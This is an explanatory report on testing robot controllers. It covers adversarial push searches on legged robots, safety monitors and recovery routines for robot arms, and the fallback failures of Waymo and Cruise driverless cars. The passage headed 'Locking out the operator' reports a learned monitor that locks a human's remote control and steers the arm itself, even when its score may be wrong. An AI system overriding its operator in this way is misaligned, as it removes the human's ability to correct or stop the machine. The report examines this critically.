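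Small mismatches are harder to notice. Choi and colleagues found that leaving out an undocumented image crop lowered one model's score by about 3 percentage points, which could easily be mistaken for noise. A slightly wrong scale might likewise leave most runs successful while the robot pushes harder or passes closer to obstacles, but none of these studies measured that.

The delay results in *ActionShift* do reveal a weakness in the policies themselves. When a policy picks up the cube every time without delay but almost never with a delay of a few steps, the failure isn't caused by a wrong setting. Testers have to add delay to find the problem, because the policy's success score without delay doesn't show it.

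## A walking robot that passed random push tests and failed a directed search

Whether a walking robot passes a push test can depend on how the pushes are chosen. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, tested a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot of about 50 kg, with forces of up to 100 N along each horizontal axis. The robot never fell in 1,000 trials of standard push tests. They also trained a second neural network to choose pushes within the same limits, and it made the robot fall every time.

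### How a second network learns to make the robot fall

The walking policy stays fixed during the search. The researchers train the second network, called the adversary, by reinforcement learning. At each control step, the adversary receives the same observations as the walking policy and outputs a disturbance. It loses a point for every step the robot stays up, so it scores highest by causing an early fall.

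At first the adversary learns very little from this signal, because a robot that never falls gives the same penalty in every run. The researchers therefore also reward the adversary for tilting the body, making it roll and pitch quickly, and pushing joint torques past a soft limit. With all these terms, training took 240 iterations. Without the torque term, the adversary still made the robot fall, but training took 720 iterations.

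A simpler design, in which the adversary gained a point whenever the walking policy lost one, failed because the adversary earned more by making the robot walk badly than by toppling it. The walking policy's reward depends mostly on following speed commands and saving effort, and a fall ends the run with a reward of zero.

An unrestricted adversary also tends to jump between the extremes of its range, which real pushes and sensor errors seldom do. To prevent this, the researchers subtract a penalty during training:

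penalty = λ × ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × …

Each factor measures the size of the weights in one layer of the network, and the product of the factors limits how much a small change in the input can change the output. The researchers set the disturbance ranges based on experience with robots in the field.

With different rewards, the same method can search for other failures. One adversary made the robot hit its own leg with its body. Another drove a knee motor past its torque limit by making the robot land on one foot in an awkward posture.

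### A thousand trials without a fall

The first walking policy is a small network with no terrain input. The robot walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s while the researchers applied one of four standard tests: a constant push, a new random push every two seconds, a full-strength push in a new random direction every two seconds, or a single push lasting 0.2 s.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

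p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.0030

The failure rate is therefore below about 3 divided by the number of trials, or 0.3%. If the 1,000 trials were split equally among the four tests, the bound for each test would be 1.2%.

A robot that falls in 0.3% of its runs and makes 100 runs a day falls about twice a week. A simulator can easily run more trials, and three million without a failure would lower the bound to one in a million. But the bound applies only to pushes drawn in the same way as in the test. In these four tests, the push changes at most once every two seconds, whereas the adversary adjusts it at every control step according to how the robot is moving. None of the tests can produce a push that follows the robot's sway, so running more of them would not have revealed the weakness.

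The timing of pushes affects how far a swaying object moves. Suppose a lightly damped structure, with a damping ratio of 0.1, leans by 1 cm under a steady push. If the push starts suddenly, the structure swings to 1.7 cm before settling at 1 cm. If the same force reverses at the end of each swing, successive peaks reach 1.7, 3.0, 3.9 and 4.6 cm. A structure that tips over at 3.5 cm would therefore survive a constant push of that strength but fall after the second reversal. The robot's fall may have been more complicated, because a walking robot also has to place its feet.

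Random trials do find common failures. In *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026), a simulated humanoid following varying speed commands fell in 21 of 1,024 runs, which puts its failure rate between roughly 1.3% and 3.1%. At that rate, 1,000 trials would almost certainly include at least one fall.

Shi and Zhang's team also invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simulated quadruped by joystick. Each had five minutes, and only three succeeded. The volunteers could change the robot's sideways and turning commands as well as push it, which gave them more options than the standard tests allow. For this comparison, the researchers trained an adversary that received no joint readings and could act only five times a second. It toppled the robot in an average of 1.38 s, after about seven adjustments, while the successful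 volunteers took between 4.0 and 11.5 s. The adversary had practised at length in simulation and the volunteers had not, so the comparison is a better measure of casual manual testing than of what a trained person could do.

### The policy from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge

The second policy was much harder to topple. It had walked robots through tunnels and caves for the team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest in underground exploration, and the researchers report that it rarely fails in the real world. It measures the height of the terrain around it and keeps a memory of earlier observations. The adversary could change three kinds of input:

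| Type of disturbance | What changes | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Forward and sideways speed | ±0.5 m/s |
| Command | Turning speed | ±0.5 rad/s |
| Observation | Estimated roll, pitch and yaw | ±3° |
| Physical | Force on the feet | ±15 N |

The physical force is only about 3% of the robot's weight. Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum in one 20 ms step, so it needed at least 0.2 s to go from zero to its maximum.

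Because nobody can reproduce the simulated forces exactly on a real robot, the hardware test used only false orientation readings and changed commands, on flat ground. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the simulated robot fell. The real robot lost its balance in a similar way, and to avoid damage the researchers stopped the run just before it hit the ground. When they scaled the errors down to 2 degrees, both robots stayed up.

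The experiment shows that 3 degrees can be enough, but it doesn't establish that 2 degrees is safe. A weaker version of this adversary failed at 2 degrees, but a new search within that limit might find a different sequence that works.

The hardware test is more useful because it compared what happened before the fall. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes falls as chaotic and hard to match between simulation and hardware. Training runs usually end once a robot is falling, so the policy has little practice in that state and its actions become erratic.

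### One disturbance was not enough

Within these ranges, the adversary could not topple the DARPA policy with commands, orientation errors or foot forces alone, but it could with any two of them or all three. Testing them one at a time would have revealed no failures, much like testing inference delay without moving the camera.

In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used hardware experiments to identify six main causes of humanoid falls: sensor noise, outside forces, slipping, tripping, delay, and differences between the robot and its model. These causes rarely occurred alone, so the team combined up to three of them in each simulated run when training a network to recognise an unavoidable fall and hand control to a protective policy.

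Whether a single type of disturbance is enough to make the robot fall depends on the policy and on the limits of the search. Pushes alone were enough with the simple policy. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), sensor noise alone destabilised another policy on a simulated ANYmal. The rate of falls per control step was 0.025% without noise, 0.029% with random noise and 0.746% with directed noise of the same maximum size. The adversary directing the noise had more freedom, because it could alter all 34 of the policy's readings and used the network's gradients to choose the direction of the error.

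The weakness also extends beyond neural networks. Shi and Zhang's team toppled a simulated quadruped that used model predictive control, which plans motions with an explicit physical model. They used the same ranges of commands and orientation errors as for the DARPA policy.

### Why random disturbances in training fall short

Developers usually prepare a policy for the real world by randomly varying friction, masses, sensor noise and pushes during training, a method called domain randomization. Shi and colleagues trained one policy with random pushes of up to 100 N that changed five times a second. It withstood larger forces than a policy trained without random pushes, but an adversary with the same 100 N limit still toppled it.

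A rough calculation suggests why the robot could pass random push tests and still fail a directed search. Suppose a fall requires seven pushes in a row, each within a particular eighth of all directions. Random pushes would produce such a sequence about once in two million attempts (8⁷). Training with random pushes would therefore expose the policy to forces of the right size but almost never to the sequence that makes it fall.

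*Keep on Going* (2025) found an even starker contrast on a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1. It kept the kinds and limits of disturbance the same for random and directed tests:

| Training | Success under random disturbances | Success under the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Random disturbances | 94.4% | 0% |
| Against an adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The random test can hardly distinguish the last two policies, because the three-point difference between them is smaller than the reported spread. The adversary separates them completely. However, the 95.7% may partly reflect familiarity, if the policy was tested against the same adversary it had trained against. A newly trained adversary would be a stricter test.

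*Keep on Going* penalizes its adversary for each intervention, so the adversary concentrates on vulnerable moments, such as the step from flat ground onto stairs. Policies trained against constant interference became too cautious and did worse when there was little disturbance.

### Repairing the policy and searching again

To repair the DARPA policy, the researchers resumed its training and replaced the random disturbances with an adversary in 5% of cases. They then trained new adversaries against the repaired policy. None made the robot fall, in simulation or on hardware, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also stayed up when an operator added further pushes.

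The repair barely affected ordinary walking. Across four kinds of simulated terrain, it changed the average speed error by at most 0.008 m/s and the average joint torque by between −1.76 and +0.42 N·m. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the real robot soon lost its balance with the original policy but stayed upright with the repaired one.

A search can fail to find a fall even when weaknesses remain. Each search tends to settle on one way of causing a fall, and the researchers say that their method cannot guarantee finding every weakness. They illustrated this by training the simple policy only with pushes from roughly the front and back. The first adversary toppled the robot to one side. After retraining, the robot resisted pushes toward that side, but a second adversary toppled it toward the other. Another round of retraining made it more resistant to pushes toward both sides. The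 researchers had created this gap on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often retraining leaves such gaps in practice.

The formula for failure-free trials also applies to repaired systems. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated quadruped facing a learned adversary stayed safe in all 50 runs with a safety filter and in 16% of runs without one. Fifty safe runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%, and that bound applies only to the adversary tested. A certified operating region would support a broader claim if its assumptions hold.

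Choosing training examples deliberately can also help when nothing disturbs the robot. In *OneSteer* (2026), a humanoid trained to imitate recorded motions failed on 501 of 7,788 clips. Its network plans each motion starting from random noise, so the researchers looked for clips where different noise produced very different plans. Of the 2% of clips with the most varied plans, 91% were failures. Retraining on 329 clips chosen this way fixed 48% of the failures, compared with 35% for 329 clips chosen at random from the same candidates. Some of both gains is luck, since the original policy succeeded on 12% of them when it was run again.

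This kind of warning sign takes much less computation than a search because it needs no simulation. In the experiment with a moved camera, disagreement between plans did not identify the runs at risk from delay, so the measure may work better for difficult motions than for difficult conditions.

### Whether a worst case says anything about risk in use

Shi and Zhang's team compared the adversary's errors with those of a real robot. While the robot walked on a flat indoor floor, they checked its estimate of its orientation against a motion-capture system. The peak errors were close to 3 degrees, and such errors tend to grow on rough or slippery ground. The team concludes that the risk of such a failure in operation is "non-negligible".

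The comparison shows that errors of this size occur, but not how often they occur in the order and with the commands needed to make the robot fail. The adversary coordinates the errors and commands and adjusts them to the robot's motion, whereas ordinary sensor errors are not chosen to cause failure. The policy's good record in the field suggests that the dangerous sequences are rare.

The failing sequences of commands and orientation errors may be more common in practice than they would be if the commands and errors were independent. A navigation program that relies on the robot's faulty orientation estimate might change its commands just when the estimate is wrong. Depending on the program, this could make a fall more or less likely. The search alone doesn't give a failure rate, so to estimate the risk, engineers would have to record both signals in the field and replay many such sequences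 in simulation.

The directed search does give a measure of each policy's margin against falling. The researchers reduced the adversary's maximum force until the robot stayed up, and compared three policies this way. The policy trained without random pushes fell under the smallest forces, the one trained with them withstood more, and the one with additional training against an adversary withstood the most. But such a ranking depends on how well each adversary was trained, because a poorly trained one makes a policy look more robust than it is.

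Tests with fixed disturbances are easier to compare and are still used. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı, 2026) reports that its quadruped controller survived 77.29% of a fixed grid of disturbances, compared with 50.35% for a conventional controller. This comparison covers only the disturbances in the grid, so a search could still find a weakness between or outside them.

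The best evidence that worst cases matter in practice comes from testing robots on ordinary terrain after training them against an adversary. In an earlier version of the *Keep on Going* experiment, a real humanoid made 20 attempts on each of five terrains. Its average success rate was 64% after training with random disturbances only and 90% after training against an adversary. On stairs, the rate rose from 45% to 85%. Nobody was choosing disturbances to topple the robot in these runs, so the training had corrected weaknesses that also mattered in normal use.

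Training with an adversary does not always help this much. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), a two-legged robot under a constant force fell after an average of 8.48 s when trained without an adversary and 9.71 s when trained with one. Modelling the robot's leg linkages properly in the simulator had already made a bigger difference, raising the average from 4.77 s to 8.48 s.

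Directed search also finds failures in robotic manipulation. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searched for small changes to an object's shape that make a robot fail to grasp or insert it, and found that the failures carried over to real hardware.

Nominal tests of the DARPA policy did not reveal the fall, but motion capture could have revealed one contributing factor: orientation errors of nearly 3 degrees during a normal walk. Those errors alone would not have predicted a fall, because the policy copes with errors of that size when nothing else changes. Finding the commands that made them dangerous required a search.

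## Who or what can recover after a robot arm is disturbed

After somebody bumps a robot arm or moves the object it is reaching for, recovery takes four steps. Something has to detect that the run is going wrong. A controller or a person then has to take over and act while the arm can still recover. Finally, control has to return to the policy in a state the policy can handle. A success rate measures only whether the whole sequence worked.

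### A learned score for when to intervene

Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, built a monitor that scores each action of a Franka arm before the arm executes it. The policy had learned two tasks from 45 human demonstrations each: picking one particular candy out of several, and putting an object in a bowl. The monitor starts from three measurements:

- Visibility is high when the object is near the centre of the camera image and falls toward the edge.
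- Recognizability is high when the policy's own vision network encodes the current image much like those in the demonstrations.
- Graspability is high when the action would bring the gripper close to a position and angle that suit a good grasp.

The importance of each measurement changes during a task. The gripper inevitably hides the object as it closes, for example, so low visibility is a bad sign only earlier on. A small network sets the weights at each moment, and the momentary score is

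h = w₁ × visibility + w₂ × recognizability + w₃ × graspability − threshold

The monitor labelled all 152 successful runs in one data set unsafe when its weights were equal. With learned weights, it correctly labelled all 152 and 116 of the 118 failed runs, but the researchers appear to have trained the weights on these same 270 runs.

An arm can have a good momentary score and still be heading for failure. A second network therefore estimates Q, the lowest value that h will reach during the rest of the run. Its training values come from finished runs, working backward from the end:

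y(t) = min(h(t), 0.99 × y(t + 1))

The last value is 1 if the task succeeded and −1 if it failed. Suppose the momentary score h is good now, at 0.4, but the run fails two steps later. The values are −1 at the end, −0.99 one step earlier and −0.98 now. Every step of a failed run gets a negative value, so Q mainly predicts whether the policy will complete the task if left alone, which is also what "safe" means in this study.

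Training Q requires many failures, which would be risky to collect on a real arm, so the researchers built a photorealistic 3D model of the scene from 100 photographs and ran the policy in it about 500 times per task. They moved objects by up to 5 cm, turned them by up to 30 degrees and disturbed the policy's actions. About 40% of the runs failed.

### Steering the arm back

The arm executes the policy's action unchanged unless Q is below zero. In that case, the software shifts the action in small steps of fixed size, each in the direction that raises Q fastest, until Q is no longer negative or it has taken ten steps. It takes 2.3 steps on average. Ahmed and Begum call the direction a heuristic because they have no model of how the arm and the object move, and they do not prove that following it keeps the arm safe.

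A model that detects unsafe actions well cannot necessarily correct them. For comparison with TAIL-Safe, the researchers trained an ordinary classifier to tell safe steps from unsafe ones. It detected unsafe steps almost as well as TAIL-Safe, but in 97.4% of unsafe cases its output hardly changed with the action, so the search had no direction to follow. It corrected only 6.9% of unsafe actions. TAIL-Safe corrected all of them, because its training makes Q highest at the demonstrated actions and lower the further an action is from them. An action counted as corrected if a reference version of the score turned positive, whether or not the arm then finished its task.

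In complete runs, the monitor raised the success rate from 20–25% to 100% on both tasks, in simulation and on the real arm. It intervened less than once per run on average. Not all the reported rates can be exact, since 25% of 50 real runs would be 12.5 runs. The tests stayed within the 5 cm and 30 degrees used in training.

The study measures regained success but does not count hard contacts or displaced neighbouring objects, so some of the successes may have been unsafe by the standards of *SafeVLA-Bench*.

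It is also unclear how early the warning comes. The main text gives 410 ms before failure and an appendix gives 23 ms, though the two figures may refer to different things. The monitor updates its three measurements every 100 ms, and the arm receives a new action every 50 ms. A 410 ms warning therefore leaves time for about eight corrective actions, while 23 ms is shorter than the interval between actions.

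### Locking out the operator

In one demonstration, a person controls the arm remotely, and the arm follows as long as the score is positive. When the person pushes the arm out of the safe region, the system locks the control device and steers the arm back. Ahmed and Begum show a single sequence and do not report the number of trials.

The monitor controls recovery and can override even a human operator. That makes sense if the operator's hand slips, provided the score is right. The researchers describe two situations in which the score is unreliable. When an object is more than 5 cm or 30 degrees from where it was in the demonstrations, the images are unlike those in training and Q can be wrong. When the arm is in an extreme configuration, no bounded safe set exists, so the recovery has no target to steer toward.

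A person watching the arm might still see what to do in either situation, but a wrong negative score would lock them out. Engineers could disable the lock whenever the object or the arm is outside the tested range. They would need to measure both positions independently of the score, because the score may be wrong.

### A guarantee that allows failures

*To Do or Not to Do*, a companion study by Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), uses a simpler safe region based on visibility and recognizability. Its "execution guarantee" means that a policy reaches its highest attainable success rate as long as the arm stays in the region. A recovery controller changes the policy's action when the arm is about to leave it.

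They tested two image-based policies on a real arm that sorted candy. The table gives success rates for the versions trained without clutter.

| Condition | Crossway Diffusion alone | With recovery | Diffusion Policy alone | With recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 62% | 86% | 68% | 85% |
| New starting position and disturbance during the run | 50% | 82% | 50% | 80% |
| New distracting objects | 52% | 84% | 48% | 84% |
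| Both changes | 42% | 84% | 45% | 83% |

With recovery, the changes lowered the success rate by only a few percentage points. The policies also did much better with recovery under familiar conditions, which suggests that they often left the region even without a disturbance. But the arm still failed in about one run in six, even though, under the formal definition, a policy kept inside the region eventually reaches its goal.

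The remaining failures probably occur partly because an arm can see and recognize an object without being able to grasp it. Ahmed and colleagues list this as a limitation, and TAIL-Safe adds graspability as a criterion. The companion study also measures only task success.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

Detection can also work without examples of failure. Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, compare each camera image with thousands from normal operation and raise an alarm if even the closest match is too different. On 467 labelled images, the detector caught 82.3% of the abnormal ones, and 73.8% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply a false alarm on about one normal image in 13, and the detector checks 15 images a second.

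After an alarm, the robot first pauses for 4 to 5 seconds. If the problem persists, it moves the arm by about 2 cm, and if that does not help, it restarts from a position that has worked before. The researchers tested this on an arm reaching for a door handle while they blocked its view or led it off course. The arm failed all 20 trials without recovery and succeeded in 15 with it. Pausing solved the problem in 3 of 48 attempts, the small movement in 3 of 45 and restarting in 9 of 42.

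Most of the five remaining failures began with a missed alarm and ended with the arm hitting the handle. A collision may hardly change the camera image, so Santhanam and colleagues suggest adding force measurements or sound. In a second task, with the pretrained policy Octo, 12 of 25 disturbed runs succeeded without recovery and 15 of 25 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Fast protection and slower repair

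An arm that has dropped an object needs to recover from the failure as well as avoid collisions. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles these two jobs separately. A fast shield checks the policy's actions before the arm executes them, and a slower repair routine takes over after a failure. The policy, a VLA, stays unchanged.

The shield uses a depth camera to locate obstacles, excluding anything the robot must touch for the task. It predicts how the gripper and any object in it will move over the next five actions, and stops the sequence before the first action that would bring either within 6.67 cm of an obstacle. If the first of the five would bring either too close, the arm retreats upward and away.

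The researchers tested the shield on a version of π0.5 already trained on 19,664 safe demonstrations. The table groups its 900 simulated runs by outcome, and the middle row is calculated by subtraction.

| Outcome | Policy alone | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Completed without a violation | 25.3% | 25.6% |
| Failed without a violation | 22.1% | 68.3% |
| Broke a safety constraint | 52.6% | 6.1% |

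The shield prevented most of the violations but hardly changed the rate of safe success, because most of the runs it made safe still failed at the task. Looking only at completed tasks would therefore have hidden its benefit. But with the shield, a real arm with an obstacle in its way completed all 20 runs without contact, compared with none without the shield.

The distance check, which is the part described as "fast", takes 21 ms. Processing the camera images takes another 171 ms, and the policy takes 48 ms. If these steps run one after another, they take 240 ms in total, almost as long as the 250 ms spanned by the five actions the shield checks.

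The repair routine starts when a vision-language model, called the Judge, compares camera images and reports that the task has failed. The system suspends the policy and then:

1. moves the arm to a position from which it can see the scene and locates the object again;
2. computes possible grasps and tries them;
3. lifts the object and checks from the gripper's width that it is holding something;
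4. carries the object close to its destination and checks again;
5. hands control back to the policy with the original instruction.

In simulation, the researchers made the arm lose an object it had lifted and moved the object 12 cm away. The policy alone finished 26 of 200 episodes (13%). With the repair routine, it finished 58 (29%). A larger model then examined some of the failures and revised the routine, and the researchers reran the failed episodes. After they did this twice, the total reached 160 (80%). That total includes episodes completed in the first run or either rerun, so it isn't comparable to the success rate of a robot that gets one chance. Some of the gain may also come from trying again.

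The revisions did fix problems, though. With a bottle of barbecue sauce, the gripper's target height in the first version was 66 mm, but the gripper jammed at about 110 mm, and only 3 of 20 episodes succeeded. Raising the target to 110 mm stopped the jamming, but the bottle often slipped. With the target at 105 mm, 11 of the remaining 14 episodes succeeded.

In another test, the researchers started the robot in 770 recorded failure states and called the repair routine directly, so the results did not depend on detecting the failure. The first version raised success from 32% to 50%, so half the runs still failed even though the repair routine always took over.

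When a repair fails, the arm tries to return to an earlier position and opens its gripper. The policy then resumes even if the return also fails, which puts it back in control of a situation that neither it nor the repair routine could handle. A safer rule might be to stop and call a person.

CarryOn measures both safety and recovery of task success, but mostly in separate experiments. The repair tests count completed tasks and do not report violations. In the published procedure, the shield checks the policy's actions but not the repair routine's movements. The researchers ran the shield and the repair routine together on a real arm serving food, but only as a demonstration.

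### When the policy and the recovery fail together

A backup is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the policy. Ahmed and Begum tested a common kind of monitor that treats disagreement between several trained copies of a policy as a warning. They trained five copies from different random starting points on shuffled data. When one safe step and one unsafe step were picked at random, the copies disagreed more on the unsafe step only 52.5% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. When the policy was wrong, the copies tended to agree on the same wrong action. Replacing the policy's action with the average of the copies' actions made the safety score worse.

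Their own monitor has more independent information because it has learned from failed runs and uses a separate general-purpose model to find the object in the image. But recognizability comes from the policy's own vision network. If that network encodes the wrong candy much like the right one, the policy may reach for the wrong candy while recognizability stays high.

The 5 cm and 30 degree limits are a more serious problem because both the alarm and the correction come from Q, which has learned only from displacements within that range. A larger displacement can therefore make the policy fail, keep the alarm from sounding and point the correction the wrong way. A blocked camera is more likely to be noticed, because graspability drops to zero when the software can't find the object.

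The 12 cm displacement in CarryOn is more than twice TAIL-Safe's limit. CarryOn's repair routine can cope with it because it searches for the object again and computes a grasp from the object's shape, rather than imitating demonstrations. The two experiments differ too much to show what TAIL-Safe would do in the same situation. A direct test would be to move the objects in TAIL-Safe's tasks by 12 cm and count how often Q stayed positive in failed runs.

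CarryOn's policy, its Judge and the model that revises its repair routine may share a weakness, because all three come from one family of vision-language models, Qwen3-VL. If the policy and the Judge both mistake ketchup for barbecue sauce, the Judge could report success with the wrong bottle. In one recorded case, the largest of the models detected that the repair routine had selected ketchup, so the models do not share every mistake, but how often they do is unknown.

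### Backup controllers with a separate proof

Engineers can avoid part of this problem with a backup controller that doesn't learn from the policy's data. Simplex systems work this way, and so does the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026). Its backup is a simple controller that pushes the system toward a resting point. Under this controller, the system provably never leaves a known set of states once inside it.

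Before each action, the software predicts what would happen if the policy acted once and the backup then took over for a fixed number of steps. The policy may act only if the predicted states, including a margin for uncertainty, stay within the safety limits and end inside the proven set. Otherwise the backup acts immediately. This tests whether recovery will still be possible after the policy's next action, and the proof requires no assumptions about the policy.

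Goodall and Belardinelli compared three backup-based methods, including their own, with two methods that only train the policy to limit violations. The backup-based methods had no safety violations in the final tests. The table gives the range of total reward on four simulated tasks.

| Task | Reward with a backup | Reward without | Safe runs without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart moving at a set speed | 31 to 65 | 152 to 171 | 81% to 98% |
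| Drive a weak car up a hill | 81 to 91 | −30 to 73 | 88% to 99.5% |
| Steer around a difficult obstacle | −2 to 23 | 15 to 34 | 0% to 94% |
| Reach a target within a speed limit | about 23 | about 23 | 0% to 97% |

The effect on performance depends on the task. On the pole task, the backup-based methods earned less than half the reward of the others, while on the hill they did better. A policy can also contribute little even when the reward is high. On a simulated one-legged robot meant to hop forward, the shield overrode the policy at every step. The robot earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright but apparently none for moving, while the two methods without a backup earned 1,005 and 624. The researchers explain that performance depends on how good the backup is and how large a set of states they can verify, which is difficult for machines that make and break contact.

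The backup is separate from the policy, but the decision to switch to it still relies on a learned model of how the system moves. Some violations occurred early in training, while that model was inaccurate. The method also assumes that the sensors measure the state with only small, known errors, which would not hold if somebody moved a camera the system relied on.

None of these tasks involves a robot arm. For an arm, the easiest backup to verify would probably be to stop or retreat. This could protect the surroundings, but it would leave a dropped object on the table, and picking it up would still require an unverified repair routine.

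## Driverless cars whose fallback met an untested situation

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so its designers must decide in advance what it does when its confidence is low or it has just hit something. In December 2025, Waymo's cars in San Francisco waited for remote staff who could not answer fast enough. In October 2023, also in San Francisco, a car run by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her while pulling over.

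In both incidents, the fallback failed in a situation that the company had apparently never tested. Both companies' cars combine learned components with programmed rules, and the published accounts do not trace either failure to a learned policy.

### How a Waymo car handles a dark traffic light

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the software also requests confirmation from remote staff, who do not drive the car, that it is safe to cross. The car then waits for an answer, which usually comes promptly, according to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the staff advise the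 car on the safest action, and it then typically proceeds.

When a car is uncertain, waiting keeps it from entering an intersection at the wrong moment, but the wait is acceptable to the people behind it only if it is short. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says that it introduced these checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and that they worked during smaller outages.

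The city's account comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on emergency and transit records. The table combines this account with Waymo's filing.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals. By its account, its cars cross them for hours without notable trouble. |
| 2:20 | The first fire crew at the burning substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it. |
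| About 3:00 | Waymo begins returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 5:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual volume, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo car stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:43 | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is keeping a fire engine from a fire. Ten minutes later, one is still on hold. |
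| About 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6:00–8:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about the cars. |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops, about two per car, that lasted two minutes or more and in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo cautions that some of these stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and that only a manual review could show whether a car needed the help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, somebody had to retrieve the car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 such cases.

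On the same day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. They did well when each crossing was judged separately, but this measure also counts a car that blocks a street for 40 minutes and then crosses correctly as a success. The length of each stop would distinguish these delayed crossings from prompt ones. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

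### Why the wait grew so quickly

Suppose the remote staff can clear 10 requests a minute. They keep up easily with 8 a minute, but if 20 a minute arrive, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 30 minutes. This can happen even when all the staff are working as fast as usual and every car is following its instructions.

The backlog also lasts longer than the surge that caused it. If requests fall back to 8 a minute, the staff reduce the backlog by only two a minute, so clearing 300 requests takes two and a half hours. This may partly explain why reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. The cars also still had to park or drive home through the blackout.

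In a real fleet the backlog eventually levels off, because a car that is waiting makes no new requests. Suppose 800 cars are in the blackout and each asks for help once in every 40 minutes of driving. At first that gives 20 requests a minute. With W cars waiting, it gives

requests per minute = (800 − W) / 40

This falls to 10, the rate the staff can handle, when W reaches 400. Half the fleet is then stopped, and each car waits 40 minutes for an answer. The company can shorten the wait by adding staff or by reducing how often the cars request help.

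These rates are invented because Waymo has not published its own. At the March hearing, the company said about 70 people were on duty at any given time for its entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 2,500 cars, or about 36 cars per person on duty.

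Such a ratio can be adequate as long as the cars need help at unrelated times. At an average of 8 requests a minute, about 240 arrive in half an hour, and chance alone seldom changes that total by more than about 30. It would almost never produce 600. A total that high requires hundreds of cars to need help for the same reason, as happens in a blackout, when they all encounter dark traffic signals.

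Response times on ordinary days also give little warning, because they stay short until demand has almost reached capacity. If requests arrive at random and the staff work like one fast clerk, the average response time in minutes is 1 / (capacity − requests), with both measured per minute. With a capacity of 10 requests a minute, the average is half a minute at 8 requests a minute, one minute at 9, and ten minutes at 9.9.

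During the blackout, some stranded cars also blocked other Waymo cars. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately. CBS News reports that cars also lost their mobile connection when the power failed. In its filing, Waymo does not mention this and attributes the delays to the number of requests.

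### When the emergency services needed help too

Waymo runs a telephone line that police, fire and ambulance crews can call when one of its cars is blocking their way. Waymo told the March hearing that the same surge in remote assistance requests delayed answers on this line. The surge therefore slowed remote assistance, which was meant to keep cars from getting stuck, and the backup for stuck cars at the same time.

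Emergency dispatchers called the line 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. At the hearing, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted waits this long with the 30 seconds state law requires, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

Crews on the street have some authority over the cars. A firefighter first tries hand signals, then speaks to the company through a microphone on the car. If remote staff cannot move the car, they can release it to the firefighter, who drives it out of the way. First responders moved stranded cars in at least four incidents that evening. Compared with the recovery sequence for robot arms, someone had noticed the problem and someone had the authority to act, but the action came too late or took a crew away from its own work.

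SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. A quarter of them involved more than one car. The agency believes this is an undercount, because city staff had more urgent things to do than write reports. It also says the cars' effect is hard to separate from the blackout's. Emergency operators took about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the large majority were unrelated to driverless cars.

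The telephone line had already failed once, on 8 June 2025, six months before the blackout. Dispatchers called it five times, for 38 minutes in total, without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

The backlog of confirmation requests was harder to foresee from normal operation, since the cars had managed smaller outages. But Waymo could have estimated how large an outage its staff could handle from three measurable numbers: how many requests the staff can clear, how often a car sends one at a dark signal, and how many cars may reach dark signals at the same time. Of the numbers involved, fleet size had changed most since the company introduced the checks.

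### What Waymo and the regulators changed

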